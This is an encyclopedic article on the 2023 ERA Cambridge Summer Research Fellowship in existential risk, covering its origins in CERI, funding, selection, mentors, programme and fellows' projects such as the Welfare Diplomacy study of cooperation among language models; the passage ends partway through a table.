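# The ERA Cambridge Summer Research Fellowship of 2023

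## How the fellowship passed from CERI to ERA and chose its 2023 cohort

The ERA Cambridge Fellowship of 2023 was a paid summer research programme in Cambridge, England, that ran for eight weeks, from 3 July to 25 August. Its 31 fellows were undergraduates, postgraduates and people early in their careers. All of them worked on existential risk (x-risk), meaning a risk of human extinction, or of civilisation permanently collapsing or losing its future potential. The Existential Risk Alliance (ERA), a small non-profit project, ran the programme and gave each fellow a research manager from its own staff and a mentor from outside.

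Applicants chose among six tracks, which ERA called cause areas. The two on artificial intelligence were technical AI safety (research on making AI systems behave safely) and AI governance (research on the rules, institutions and policies that direct how people build and use AI). Biosecurity, climate change and nuclear security had a track each, and "miscellaneous and meta" was the catch-all. In 2024 the programme narrowed to AI alone.

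### A student project splits in two

ERA was new in 2023, but the fellowship was in its third year. Nandini Shiralkar, a student at Trinity College, started it during the pandemic, according to Trinity College Cambridge's *Aspiring existential risk researchers complete summer fellowship programme*. It began at the Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative (CERI), a university project dating from April 2021. By the summer of 2022, CERI was paying fellows £5,600 for ten weeks and had more than 650 applications for about 24 places. Shiralkar wrote that year that CERI's team had grown from six people to twelve and had rebuilt the programme on a different model from the first summer's.

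A 2023 round was not certain. When Will Aldred of CERI posted the talks from the closing symposium in *CERI Research Symposium Presentations (incl. Youtube links)* (Aldred, 2022), he told potential applicants that CERI was still evaluating its impact and thinking about long-term strategy, and would post again "if and when" it opened another round.

On 13 December 2022, Shiralkar announced the split between CERI and ERA on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. In *Announcing ERA*, posted under her username, nandini (2022), she explained that CERI had grown into an umbrella for several projects. Students ran some of these on their own, such as an introductory course on existential risks, while students and full-time organisers ran the fellowship together. CERI would now be an ordinary Cambridge student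 group with local projects, and ERA would take over the fellowship as its only project. CERI survived the split, and Good Ventures' *Cambridge Existential Risk Initiative* (2023) lists a December 2023 grant of £24,551 (revised figure) for the student group's expenses.

The main reason for the new name was that the old one was confusing. CHERI, CERI, SERI, BERI and LERI were all existential-risk groups, and Shiralkar was tired of explaining which one was hers. She also hoped a new name would reach people the old one had missed, and she liked that "ERA" was short and had pleasant associations.

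Chris Leong, commenting under the announcement, said he would have kept "Cambridge" in the name for its prestige. He thought people in effective altruism tend to underrate prestige, and that it mattered more here than ending the confusion over acronyms. Shiralkar replied that ERA might one day want to run a similar programme in another city, and that the 2023 round would still be called the ERA Cambridge Fellowship. This answers much of the objection, because a student deciding where to apply, or an employer later reading a CV, would mostly see the programme's name rather than the organisation's.

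### The grant, the sponsor and the pay

Open Philanthropy, an American foundation that had also supported the 2022 round, paid for the fellowship. Good Ventures' *Existential Risk Alliance* (2023) dates the award to January 2023. Open Philanthropy's page now lists the grant as £661,720 (about $822,620) and notes that the amount was updated in April 2025. An earlier version of the page listed £815,760 (about $1,014,116), so the listed amount fell by £154,040, nearly a fifth. Open Philanthropy gives no reason for the change, but the grantee may have returned unspent money.

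EA Forum's *Existential Risk Alliance* puts ERA's total funding from Open Philanthropy at roughly $1,750,000 as of December 2023. That is almost exactly the sum of the unrevised grant and the "nearly $750,000" that EA Forum's *Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative* records for CERI by July 2022. Using the revised grant instead gives a total of a little under $1.6 million.

At this point ERA was a project without its own legal status, fiscally sponsored by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation whose operations team supports outside projects. In fiscal sponsorship, an established charity extends its legal and tax status to a project that has none, receives grants on the project's behalf, and answers to the tax authorities for how the project spends them. Northeastern University School of Law's *Fiscal Sponsorships* (2025) describes the two most common American versions. Under the "comprehensive"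 model, the project becomes a programme of the sponsor, its staff become the sponsor's staff, and the sponsor makes the final decisions about operations, usually for a fee of 10–15%. Under the "pre-approved grant" model, the project remains a separate body, runs its own affairs and receives the money through formal grants from the sponsor, for a fee of 4–9%.

Rethink Priorities' service has features of both. Its *Special Projects* lists payroll, accounting, visa support and the hiring of a project's people through the sponsor's own British and American entities, which resembles the comprehensive model. However, Rethink Priorities left decisions about the project to the project's founders. The arrangement allowed ERA, which had no company, payroll or visa licence of its own, to take on several dozen people for a summer. Applicants to the fellowship applied through Rethink Priorities' hiring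 software. The arrangement was temporary, and by early 2024 Rethink Priorities was describing ERA as an independent non-profit.

Fellows earned £600 a week, equivalent to £31,200 a year, for a total of £4,800 over the eight weeks. The weekly rate was about 7% higher than the £560 that fellows received in 2022, but the total was lower because the programme was shorter. Fellows in Cambridge also got free accommodation, food at the office, paid travel to the city and a desk. Salaries for 31 fellows add up to £148,800, less than a quarter of even the revised grant. The rest had to cover housing, travel, staff and the sponsor.

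### From 631 applications to 31 fellows

Oscar Delaney, the research manager for biosecurity, published an account of the selection, *Hiring Retrospective* (OscarD, 2023), while the fellowship was still running. Most of what follows comes from that post.

ERA kept its application form open for 22 days, until 5 April 2023, although the December announcement had promised applications by late January or early February. The delay may be partly because ERA was still advertising until mid-February for the research managers who would read the forms. The organisers later wished they had started sooner, to leave time for visas and travel and because some candidates had competing offers with short deadlines.

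Most applicants heard of the fellowship through people they knew or through effective altruism channels. ERA's climate research manager, Futerman (2023), also advertised the climate track to a geoengineering mailing list in *Existential Risk Alliance Summer Research Fellowship*, noting that earlier fellows had studied reflecting sunlight to cool the planet. Each referral source's share of fellows was close to its share of applications, so applicants from effective altruism channels do not seem to have had a marked advantage, though this is a coarse check with only 31 fellows.

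ERA received 631 applications from 556 people, since some applied to more than one cause area. More than half arrived in the last three days.

| Cause area | Applications | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI governance | 167 | 27% |
| Technical AI safety | 127 | 20% |
| Climate change | 100 | 16% |
| Biosecurity | 96 | 15% |
| Miscellaneous and meta | 86 | 14% |
| Nuclear security | 51 | 8% |

These figures add up to 627, four fewer than the stated total. OscarD does not explain the difference, but it is too small to matter. Nearly half of the applications were for the two AI tracks, and the programme dropped the other four tracks a year later.

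Applicants sent a CV, to which ERA gave very little weight, and wrote answers to open-ended questions. Everyone answered the same questions about motivation, reasoning and experience, and each cause area added questions about its subject. Based on these answers, ERA invited 80 people to an interview of about half an hour with the research manager for their area. Every candidate in an area got the same interview questions. Some tested knowledge of the field, and others tested how clearly a candidate could reason about an unfamiliar problem.

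To rank the candidates within an area, ERA took a rough weighted average of their two scores, giving the written application a weight of five and the interview a weight of three. For example, a candidate who scored 9 out of 10 on the application and 6 in the interview would get (5 × 9 + 3 × 6) / 8, or about 7.9. A candidate who scored 7 and 9 would get (5 × 7 + 3 × 9) / 8, or 7.75, and rank lower, though a plain average would put them ahead by 8 to 7.5. ERA gave the application more weight because it was much longer than the interview. That is a sensible reason, since more material usually makes a score steadier, but it doesn't show that the application was better at identifying good researchers.

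The weights did not help ERA choose between cause areas, because a 7 from one research manager did not mean the same as a 7 from another. ERA instead used its judgement to decide how many places each area deserved. It had expected to fill about 20 places, three or four per area, and to interview at least three people for each place. It held 80 interviews, four for each planned place. The organisers then liked so many of the applications that they made room for 31 fellows, which lowered the ratio to about 2.6 interviews per place.

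ERA reports an acceptance rate of 5%, which is the rate per application. The rate was 5.6% per person and 39% for those who reached an interview.

### Who the fellows were, and where

The cohort had 16 men, 13 women and 2 people who were non-binary or did not specify a gender. Most applicants were men, but the majority was smaller than in earlier rounds or in the research field at large. Ten fellows came from the United States and nine from the United Kingdom, and no more than two came from any other country. Trinity College Cambridge lists France, the Netherlands, Dubai, Israel, South Africa, Australia and New Zealand as the other places of origin. ERA thought more geographic variety would be good for the field but said it was unsure how to achieve it.

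With 11 or so extra places to fill, ERA could not host everyone, so it offered some candidates remote fellowships. *Introducing the Insights of an ERA Forum Sequence* (nandini, 2023), which Shiralkar posted in July 2023, again under her username, lists accommodation, office food, travel and desk space as benefits for in-person fellows only. It also lists Hanna Pálya as a second manager, alongside Delaney, for the in-person biosecurity fellows.

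Trinity's article nonetheless describes all 31 fellows as coming to Cambridge, which is probably a simplification. Looking back on the summer's events, ERA's staff wrote of bringing together 24 researchers and separately mentioned how much the remote fellows had got out of the talks. If 24 is the number who worked in Cambridge, seven were remote. Both accounts could be true if every remote fellow visited at some point, but nothing in ERA's posts suggests that they did.

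Some of the in-person fellows already lived in Cambridge. ERA later considered whether to class such fellows as remote in future, while still letting them use the office, and give their in-person places to people who would not otherwise come to Cambridge.

### How long should an application take?

ERA told applicants to spend no more than two hours on the form. The seventeen fellows who later answered a survey had spent an average of 6.8 hours, with answers ranging from one hour to twenty and a standard deviation of 5.8. ERA called its advice unrealistic and a mistake. Nine of the seventeen found the form slightly too long, and eight found it about right.

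But these answers came only from applicants who got in. Nobody surveyed the other 525, who may well have spent less time and may have been less forgiving about the time required. If 6.8 hours were typical of all 631 applications, the round would have taken about 4,300 hours of applicants' time, compared with about 1,260 at the advertised two hours. The process may also have been unfair, because anyone who kept to the advertised time was competing with people who had worked on their answers for a day or more.

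A commenter called Rina had warned ERA about this under the December 2022 announcement, recalling how long the CERI form had taken and asking for a short first filter. For a deliberately low estimate, Rina counted only the weakest fifth of 650 applicants, about 130 people, and assumed that each would spend an hour on an unsuccessful application. A 20-minute form would save 87 of those 130 hours. Rina also knew people who had spent more than five hours applying and were frustrated to get no feedback, and thought this was especially wasteful for applicants who had narrowly missed out.

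Moritz von Knebel, who had been through the CERI process and would soon be ERA's research manager for AI governance, disagreed that the time was wasted. Turning a vague idea into a proposal had made him go through the research agendas of several fields, and he thought the time would have been well spent even if CERI had rejected him. He also doubted that students would otherwise have used the hours much better. He agreed with Rina about feedback, but could not see how to provide it without one person spending a few hundred hours on it. Shiralkar added that CERI had designed the 2022 form to teach applicants as well as to select them, and that several had told her they learned something from it.

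Von Knebel admitted that he might be biased, and all the evidence on his side may be biased too, because it comes from people who won a place or who wrote in to say thank you. A long form plausibly helps some applicants think, but it is less clear that it helps the typical rejected applicant enough to justify six or seven hours of work. If anything, the 2023 survey suggests that Rina's assumption of one hour was far too low. ERA eventually moved some way towards Rina's view. In its retrospective, it proposed a slightly shorter form, honesty about how long the form takes, and perhaps a second written stage for candidates under closer consideration.

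ERA handled feedback better in the 2023 round than Rina had feared. It responded to 19 of the 23 people who asked for feedback, with anything from a few lines to a call. It also sent offers 16 days after the deadline. However, the rejection emails contained so many links to other opportunities that some spam filters caught them, and the recipients thought ERA had ignored them.

### What the scores could show

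ERA also regretted parts of its marking process. Its assessors had read each application from start to finish, so a strong first answer could influence the score for the next one, and two assessors might mark to different standards. ERA wanted one person to mark every answer to a given question instead. It assumed that this would mean waiting until after the deadline, but Jamie Harris, who ran a programme with 750 applicants that year, replied that an assessor can stop and return to the same question later. ERA also wanted the application form to enforce word limits, because it had found penalising long answers by hand slow and arbitrary. Finally, it wanted a practice interview for managers who had never conducted one.

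Among the 80 people interviewed, form scores and interview scores were positively but not very strongly correlated, and the interviews changed the ranking considerably. ERA took this as a sign that the interviews were worth holding, reasoning that if the two scores had matched closely, the form alone would have been enough.

Joseph Lemien, another commenter, pointed out that this comparison suffers from range restriction. ERA interviewed only people who had done well on the form. Among people with similar form scores, there is little variation left for the interview to track, so the correlation will look weak even if it is strong across the whole pool. (Height matters a great deal in basketball, but much less if one only compares professional players.)

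The effect can be large. When people are selected on one of the two scores, a correlation of *r* in the full pool shrinks to *ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²) among those selected, where *u* is the standard deviation of that score among those selected divided by its standard deviation among everyone. If form scores had followed a bell curve and ERA had interviewed exactly the top 13%, *u* would be about 0.43, and a correlation of 0.7 among all applicants would fall to about 0.39 among the interviewees. ERA's actual process was more complicated, with six separate pools, and it did not publish its correlation. Still, a modest correlation among the 80 interviewees is compatible with a strong one among all 631 applicants.

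Lemien concluded that ERA could possibly, even likely, have done without interviews. The statistics do not support so strong a conclusion. ERA interviewed only the 80 applicants remaining from the original 631, and within that group the form was a poor guide to how people would interview. The interviews may therefore have measured something the form missed, but the correlation would also be weak if half an hour of conversation were mostly noise. To tell which was true, ERA would have needed to know how well each score predicted the quality of a fellow's work. When another commenter, Angelina Li, asked what a hiring manager should do about the problem, Lemien had no ready remedy beyond more humility about one's methods.

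ERA cared about its counterfactual impact, the difference the programme made compared with what would have happened without it. Even if it could have predicted perfectly who would do the best work, choosing those people might have been a mistake, because a brilliant applicant with three other offers may gain little from a fourth. ERA turned down some people as over-qualified for this sort of reason. It considered asking all applicants what they would do with their summer if rejected, but decided against it because the question would have rewarded people for making their alternatives sound worse than they were. It referred some candidates to other programmes, including CHERI, the University of Chicago's XLab and SERI MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers.

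## Mentors, research managers and the eight-week programme

ERA sent its offers in late April, about ten weeks before the fellowship began. Each successful applicant had outlined a research project in the application, but ERA did not ask anyone to bring a supervisor. Its staff used the weeks until July to refine the outlines and find an expert to advise on each project.

ERA split the job usually done by one PhD supervisor between a mentor, who knew the subject, and a research manager, who checked that the work was getting done. Mentors were researchers or policymakers. They helped to adjust the scope of a project before the start, discussed the research during the summer and commented on the results. According to ERA, research managers advised fellows on their proposals and helped to find their mentors, then tracked the fellows' progress during the programme, helped those who got stuck and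 tried to improve communication between fellows and mentors.

Each cause area had its own manager, according to nandini's list. Moritz von Knebel, who was also ERA's associate director, managed the AI governance fellows, and Tilman Räuker managed those in technical AI safety. Oscar Delaney and Hanna Pálya shared biosecurity. Irina Gueorguiev managed nuclear security, Gideon Futerman climate change, and Joël Christoph the miscellaneous and meta track. Trinity College Cambridge also gives the total as seven managers, which is one for every four or five fellows.

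### From an outline to a proposal and a mentor

The managers' first task was to help each fellow write a theory of change, an account of how the project was supposed to lead to its goal. A fellow writing about AI regulation, for example, would have to say who might use the findings and what they might do differently. Managers also had a six-question checklist covering who should be involved, what success would look like, when the project was due, where the fellow could go for help, why the project mattered, and how the fellow should approach it.

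Managers sometimes didn't know a fellow's field well, but they could ask all of these questions without that knowledge. They worked from the fellow's proposal, asked open-ended questions and pointed the fellow to people or reading that could fill the gaps. ERA found the theory of change most useful when a project changed direction during the summer. The fellow could go back to it, find the assumption that had turned out to be wrong and start again from there.

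To find mentors, ERA published an interest form where researchers could describe projects they would like to support and the kind of fellow they preferred. ERA then sent each researcher a list of fellows with similar interests, and arranged the mentorship if the researcher wanted to mentor someone on it. This process probably suited fellows whose topics were close to the volunteers' own work and left the managers to find mentors for everyone else.

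Mentors earned £40 an hour. In its March 2023 call for applications, ERA promised fellows weekly mentorship. If that meant an hour a week, mentoring cost £320 per fellow over the eight weeks and about £9,900 for the whole cohort, a fifteenth of the fellows' salaries. ERA was therefore more likely to have trouble finding suitable mentors than paying them.

ERA still divides the work this way. In the edition planned for early 2027, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, each fellow will have a mentor for an hour a week and a research manager from the core team. The manager now makes the final match between fellow and mentor, though fellows can suggest names.

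### The mentors of 2023

ERA's *2023 Mentors* has twelve names:

| Mentor | Affiliation | Field |
|---|---|---|
| Christopher Byrd | RAND, an American policy research institute | AI governance, US–China relations, defence |
| Krystal Jackson | Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank | Effects of AI on cyber capabilities |
| Claire Boine | University of Ottawa; Artificial and Natural Intelligence Toulouse Institute | AI law, including liability |
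| Onni Aarne | Rethink Priorities | Technical ways to govern the computing power behind AI |
| Ashwin Acharya | Rethink Priorities | US regulation of AI |
| Shaun Ee | Rethink Priorities | Technology, security and geopolitics |
| Alan Chan | Mila, an AI institute in Montreal | Technical AI safety and AI governance |
| Herbie Bradley | University of Cambridge; EleutherAI, an AI research group | Large language models, AI governance |
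| Lauro Langosco | University of Cambridge | Safety of systems smarter than humans |
| Tomek Korbak | University of Sussex | Aligning language models with human preferences |
| Matthew Gentzel | University of Maryland | Nuclear policy, AI forecasting and strategy |
| S. J. Beard | Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), Cambridge | Philosophy, existential risk |

Ten of the twelve worked mainly on AI. Six worked in governance, two in technical safety, and Chan and Bradley in both. Nobody on the list specialised in climate change or biosecurity, although ERA had fellows in both areas, so the list must be incomplete. It also omits Carlos Gutierrez of the Future of Life Institute and the OECD, whom ERA elsewhere names as the mentor of Claire, a fellow working on the United Nations and AI. The share of all mentors who worked on AI may therefore differ from the five-sixths on the list.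 Some of the information is also old, as Gentzel's biography mentions a course due to start in autumn 2018.

The list is a better guide to the AI tracks. The governance mentors mostly came from think tanks, and three of them worked for Rethink Priorities, ERA's fiscal sponsor. A member of the same Rethink Priorities team mentored Iyngkarran, a fellow who studied cyber attacks by advanced AI. All four mentors whose work was at least partly technical were still PhD students. Trinity's article describes a mentor as typically a more senior researcher in the field. These PhD students were senior to an undergraduate fellow, but the gap could be only a few years. That may have mattered less than it would in an older field, since doctoral students do much of the hands-on work on language models.

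### How much time did a manager spend on each fellow?

ERA gives a range for each part of the manager's job. Multiplying the weekly figures by eight gives these totals:

| Task | Hours per fellow |
|---|---|
| Theory of change and reading, before the start | 2–5 |
| Weekly meeting (1 hour) and preparation (30 minutes) | 12 |
| Comments on drafts, emails and code | 0–4 |
| Discussing ideas, careers and existential risk | 0–8 |
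| Chance conversations and online chat | 0–12 |
| Review of the final work | 1–2 |
| **Total** | **15–43** |

A manager with four or five fellows would have spent between 7 and 20 hours a week on them during the summer, plus about six hours in total preparing the programme of events.

The lowest and highest totals differ by 28 hours, and the two rows for conversation account for 20 of them. ERA's staff had not expected to spend so much time chatting, and some fellows said these informal talks were the most valuable part of having a manager. Some asked their managers to bring up the project during coffee breaks. ERA assumed other fellows would find this stressful, so managers discussed the project with them on breaks only when it came up naturally. Casual contact also depended on whether a manager was often in the office or worked remotely, and remote fellows presumably got less of it too.

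The weekly meeting was more structured. Most managers used a template based on one by Shiralkar, ERA's executive director. Her agenda for week 2 began with a quick check-in, then covered the midpoint presentation, with advice to care more about content than polished slides. The manager then asked how the fellow's goals had shifted, left time for anything the fellow wanted to discuss, and agreed with the fellow on concrete work for the following week.

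Agreeing on the next week's work helped some fellows notice when a plan was too optimistic. ERA's examples are a fellow who expects to write a section in a day and one who plans to use an existing implementation in a software library when no such implementation exists.

### The calendar

The fellowship began on a Monday, and ERA held an introductory workshop of eight sessions over the next two days. Most of the speakers came from CSER. They covered the history, ethics and governance of existential risk, methods for thinking about the future, and how to do a literature review. Michael Aird of Rethink Priorities explained theories of change in a recorded session, and he visited in person the following week.

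ERA found that fellows who had never engaged with existential risk before got the most from the workshop, while a few with more experience found it slightly less useful. The workshop shaped some fellows' research questions, and others thought it might have changed their direction if they had not already settled on one. The timing probably made it harder to change direction, because every fellow had to submit an abstract, including a theory of change, by the end of that week. Anyone who changed their mind on Wednesday had two days to rewrite it. Some fellows later suggested that ERA should engage with them more before the programme started.

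In week 3 the fellows visited Trajan House in Oxford, which then housed the Future of Humanity Institute (a university research centre) and several effective altruism organisations. They gave midpoint presentations in week 5. In week 8 they presented their work at a research symposium and handed in their final deliverables.

ERA says in one place that it ran 34 speaker events and in another that it ran 35. ERA's full published list has 34 rows, but one is only a heading for the Oxford trip, which leaves 33 events. Eighteen of these took place in the first three weeks and seven in week 7, shortly before the final deadline.

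Eight of the 33 events were wholly or partly about AI. Eric Drexler gave a session in Oxford on "comprehensive AI services", Drexler's idea that advanced AI may arrive as many systems for particular tasks rather than as one general agent. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, presented an initial plan for alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Matthijs Maas of CSER and the Legal Priorities Project spoke in week 7 about whether to pause AI, drawing on the history and ethics of technological restraint. Sébastien Krier of Google DeepMind answered questions the same week.

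About a quarter of the events were on AI, though nearly half of the applications had been for the AI tracks. Eleven events dealt with existential risk in general, and the rest included talks on nuclear negotiations and climate change governance, along with workshops on writing, forecasting and self-care. ERA chose this breadth because it wanted fellows to better understand the whole field as well as their own topic.

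The reading groups had the same purpose. An outside facilitator led one on existential risk, called APOCALYPSE. Other groups covered AI and nuclear risk, and some fellows joined an existing Cambridge group on catastrophic biological risks. From week 3, ERA paid for dinner for fellows who met to discuss research papers, and two fellow-led groups formed as a result. Anyone could join a group outside their own cause area, and almost every event and reading group drew people from several areas.

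### No official line

During the summer, ERA's staff sent the fellows a Slack message explaining how they chose speakers. They wrote that there was "no 'Official ERA line' on most issues" in existential risk and that they probably disagreed among themselves about important ones. Fellows did not have to agree with the speakers and were welcome to challenge them. Some people on the programme had strong ties to effective altruism and others had none. ERA didn't expect anyone to support or criticise the movement, but it did expect everyone to be respectful. The staff asked fellows to tell them if they felt pressure to see existential risk in a certain way, even if they couldn't say where the pressure came from.

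The choice of speakers suggests that the policy was at least partly followed. Several were part of the effective altruism community, while others were ambivalent about it or critical. One of the last speakers was David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University. His talk had the same title as a paper which argues that believing in very high existential risk can weaken the case for working to reduce it, because if the danger will stay high for centuries, preventing one catastrophe leaves only a little time before the next. ERA could easily have left him out if it had wanted its fellows to accept the usual case for its work.

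This neutrality was limited, because ERA assessed applicants partly on their motivation to reduce existential risks and required every project to serve that purpose. Fellows could disagree about which risks mattered and what to do about them, but ERA had favoured people who thought the subject was important.

ERA has only medium confidence that the first week's talks signalled to fellows that disagreement was welcome, but it is more confident that the reading groups got people talking across cause areas. It also admits that the mood may have depended on the particular fellows and managers, which would make it hard to reproduce. ERA quotes one alumnus, Ximena, as saying that engaging with ideologies they disagreed with helped them see that they could contribute something new. However, ERA chose which alumni to feature, and someone who had felt out of place would have been less likely to appear.

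### What the fellows thought

ERA surveyed the fellows after the programme. Their mean satisfaction was 8.4 out of 10 for the knowledge they gained, 7.7 for the events and 7.1 for the research skills they gained. They also rated research management highly, but ERA gives no figure for it.

The scores come from an anonymous survey that a majority of fellows answered, but ERA does not report how many did or how widely their answers varied. It acknowledges that unhappy fellows may have been less inclined to reply. If only 16 of the 31 answered, the smallest possible majority, and the other 15 would have given an average of 6 for knowledge, the mean for the whole cohort would be about 7.2 instead of 8.4. ERA's own staff also wrote up the results, and satisfaction does not show how much fellows learned. The gap between the knowledge and skills scores is more informative than either score alone,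 because a fellow who was generous about one was probably generous about both.

In their written comments, too, many fellows said they had learned from the first week's workshop and the reading groups, and many noted the lack of training in the specific research skills their projects needed. ERA agreed that it had tried to provide this training "rather unsuccessfully". It said that the skills differ too much between projects. Someone doing mathematical work on AI agents, for example, shares few methods with someone analysing treaties. ERA added that the field offers early-career researchers little training in good methods. Both points seem fair, but they make the mentor's role more important, because a mentor was best placed to teach a method that only one fellow needed.

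Most of the negative comments about events concerned last-minute planning and short notice. ERA tended to put an event in a calendar without announcing it clearly. One fellow gave the events 9 for quality and 2 for organisation. ERA noted that planning late gave speakers more flexibility, but this doesn't explain why it didn't announce events clearly once it had arranged them.

Fellows also had fewer chances to network than ERA intended. ERA planned to start with skills and friendships and introduce fellows to outside experts later in the summer. But fellows wanted more time for research as their deadlines approached, and many people were on holiday in August. ERA could have foreseen the holidays, since it had announced the programme's dates in March. The symposium would have been an obvious occasion for introductions, but few outside guests were there.

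Individual contacts worked better. Ram Eirik Glomseth, an undergraduate fellow, told Trinity College Cambridge that senior researchers had been surprisingly willing to discuss the project and suggest other experts. After one talk, several fellows took up the speaker's offer of a follow-up call. ERA concluded that visits to other organisations, like the Oxford trip, might work better than general networking events. Many fellows rated the other fellows as the most important part of the programme, and ERA had to do little to bring them together beyond putting them in the same office.

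Opinions of the research managers varied more. Fellows praised them for being available, giving quick and detailed comments, and reassuring people who doubted they deserved their place. But some fellows thought the managers were too junior. ERA connected this with a feeling that parts of the programme could have been more professional, such as urgent last-minute messages and the lack of a standard way to approach potential mentors. It doubted that more senior people would have wanted the job. It also noted that it had first advertised the role as "Cause Area Lead", which may have attracted different applicants than "research manager" would have.

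Most fellows found it considerably more valuable to discuss their subject with their mentor than with their manager, as the division of labour would suggest. For them, a junior manager who was organised and easy to reach may have been enough. The arrangement worked less well when a mentor had little time, because the fellow then needed a manager who knew the subject. Some fellows asked for more joint meetings with their mentor and manager, which would at least have helped the manager notice when a mentor was short of time.

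A few fellows and managers were also poorly matched. One fellow felt that their manager was not very invested in the project, apparently because the two saw the world differently. Another fellow and their manager had different ambitions for the project. Neither case seems to have done serious damage, but ERA thought it should have noticed the first one earlier.

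## What the fellows researched and what they did next

Every fellow worked on a research project, but ERA's main aim was to produce researchers, not publications. Shiralkar told Trinity College Cambridge that the programme was more a hub for people with a common mission, and that research should change something in the world rather than just sit in a journal.

*ERA's Theory of Change* (Shiralkar, Räuker and von Knebel, 2023) explained how the fellowship was supposed to reduce existential risk. ERA would recruit promising junior people, teach them about existential risk, introduce them to experts and let them find out whether research suited them. More of them would then enter the field and stay in it, and the field would produce more and better research. The paper did not try to defend the final step, from better research to lower risk, but acknowledged that people could dispute it and listed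 other papers on the question.

They did rate their confidence in eight other assumptions:

| Assumption | Confidence | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| People want this kind of fellowship | High | Over 600 applications; talks with funders |
| ERA has the resources to run it | High | Two earlier rounds; funding, staff and an office |
| Fellows are receptive to learning | High | At least 81% named learning as a top priority beforehand |
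| Networking leads to collaboration | High | Earlier fellows valued it most; outside studies |
| The projects suit the fellows | Medium | ERA chose mentors individually |
| Hands-on work helps people judge their fit | Medium | Survey of the 2022 fellows; outside studies |
| Established people will engage with fellows | Medium | The range of speakers ERA could attract |
| Fellows stay in existential risk research | Low | Personal contact and online searches |

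According to a footnote, "low" meant a lack of evidence rather than serious doubt. Even so, the whole plan depends on the last row, and two of the four "high" ratings are only about whether ERA could fill and run a fellowship. The evidence on networking is also weaker than its rating suggests, because fellows can enjoy meeting people without working with them.

The authors also saw a moderate risk that fellows would produce little research, form few useful connections or leave the field because of a bad experience. They thought the risk of poor skills training was low, although research skills later got the lowest of the three survey scores that ERA published.

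Success was harder to define. ERA aimed partly to let fellows test their fit for the field, so a fellow could count as a success whether they stayed in research or tried it and gave it up. The authors asked whether they could tell real success from "simply rationalising all positive outcomes", but did not have an answer.

### Diplomacy without a winner

Gabriel Mukobi, a computer scientist from Stanford, spent the summer studying whether AI systems can cooperate. Mukobi tested them on a modified version of Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players control European powers of the early twentieth century. Players negotiate in private, then move military units to capture supply centres, and the first to hold 18 of the 34 centres wins. Players can gain only at each other's expense, so a skilled player spends much of the game deceiving the others.

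*Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach et al., 2023) changes three rules of Diplomacy. The game ends after a fixed number of years, there is no winner, and each player tries to collect as many "welfare points" as possible. Every winter, players receive points equal to their supply centres minus their units on the board. For example, a player with five centres and two units gets three points, and one with five of each gets none. Players can therefore score more by disarming, as long as their neighbours don't take advantage of it.

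The researchers proved that rational players could sustain a peace on a simplified board with at least six players. Everyone takes one neutral centre and disbands all units in the same winter, and if anyone cheats, the others seize the cheat's centres. This arrangement is a Nash equilibrium because no player can do better by changing only their own plan. Agreeing to disarm earlier is better for everyone, except two years before the end, when a cheat can rearm and grab undefended centres too late for the others to respond.

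They then tested six language models on the full board: GPT-4, the base version of GPT-4 (without the later training that makes it a chatbot), GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0, Claude Instant 1.2 and Llama 2 70B. Each model played five games, with copies of it playing all seven powers. A game lasted ten game years, with three rounds of messages per turn. The models had no special training for the game. A prompt gave them the rules, the board and recent messages, and they replied with private reasoning, orders and messages to other players.

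To score a game, the researchers divided each player's points by the number of years and took the geometric mean across the seven players. This rewards equality, because one player with no points makes the whole score zero. The best possible score is (5⁶ × 4)^(1/7), or about 4.84. To reach it, the players split the centres peacefully in the first year and disband all their units, which gives six players five points a year and one player four.

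GPT-4 scored highest and Claude Instant lowest. Only GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 did better than choosing moves at random. This result is hard to reconcile with the paper's introduction, which describes most of the models as attaining high welfare. The abstract more cautiously limits the claim to state-of-the-art models.

Even the good scores depended on every player behaving well. The researchers built an "exploiter" that played like GPT-4 until the other players had few units left or three years had passed. It then switched to a policy trained for conquest, and returned to disarming near the end to collect points. A single exploiter profited at the others' expense. The language models often failed to defend themselves and kept describing the attacker as peaceful long after the attacks had begun. They could cooperate with copies of themselves, but they did not punish cheating, and the peace in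 the proof relies on that punishment.

The researchers also found that players stole far fewer centres in Welfare Diplomacy than in the ordinary game. This supports their case for using the new rules to test cooperation, but it reveals little about the models, since the rules reward players for keeping fewer units. The experiments were also small. Long prompts made each game expensive, and the researchers ran only one game for each exploiter or pair of exploiters.

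The paper was only partly an ERA project. ERA funded Mukobi during the work, while Hannah Erlebach contributed as a summer fellow at the Center on Long-Term Risk. Alan Chan, an ERA mentor that year, supervised the paper jointly with Jesse Clifton. Chan and Clifton had already published a paper on measuring cooperation in language models in March 2023. ERA seems to have given Mukobi the time and some of the contacts to join an existing line of research.

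A workshop at NeurIPS 2023, a major AI conference, accepted the paper. The models it tested are now three years old, so its scores don't show how current models would perform, but the game can still be used as a test. Mukobi went on to related work, and Stanford HAI's page *Gabriel Mukobi* links to a brief on a simulated wargame that tested whether language models escalate military and diplomatic crises.

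### What should the UN do about AI?

Claire Dennis had recently earned a master's degree from Princeton and had more experience than most fellows. She had been an American diplomat and a strategic consultant in the UN Secretary-General's office, according to United Nations University's *Claire Dennis*. She researched what the UN could usefully do about foundation models, which are AI models, such as GPT-4, trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks.

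Hausenloy and Dennis published the resulting working paper, *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models*, in September 2023. They addressed it to an advisory body on AI that the UN had just announced. They argued that developers could not predict what their models would be able to do, that tests could not prove a model safe, and that anyone could copy a model once it was public. A few companies, mostly American, controlled the technology.

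They described the race between these companies as a tragedy of the commons, in which every developer uses up some of society's limited capacity to absorb new technology. They thought only regulation that bound all developers could slow the race, because a company that slowed down alone would just fall behind while its competitors carried on.

People had suggested several existing institutions as models for governing AI. Hausenloy and Dennis compared four of them and did not think the UN could simply copy any:

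| Model | Attraction | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| International Atomic Energy Agency | Inspections; regulators might track AI chips as they track uranium | No agreed standards to inspect against; few qualified evaluators |
| CERN, the European physics laboratory | Countries could pool money and equipment for safety research | Its founders built it to do science, not to limit risk; companies have little reason to join |
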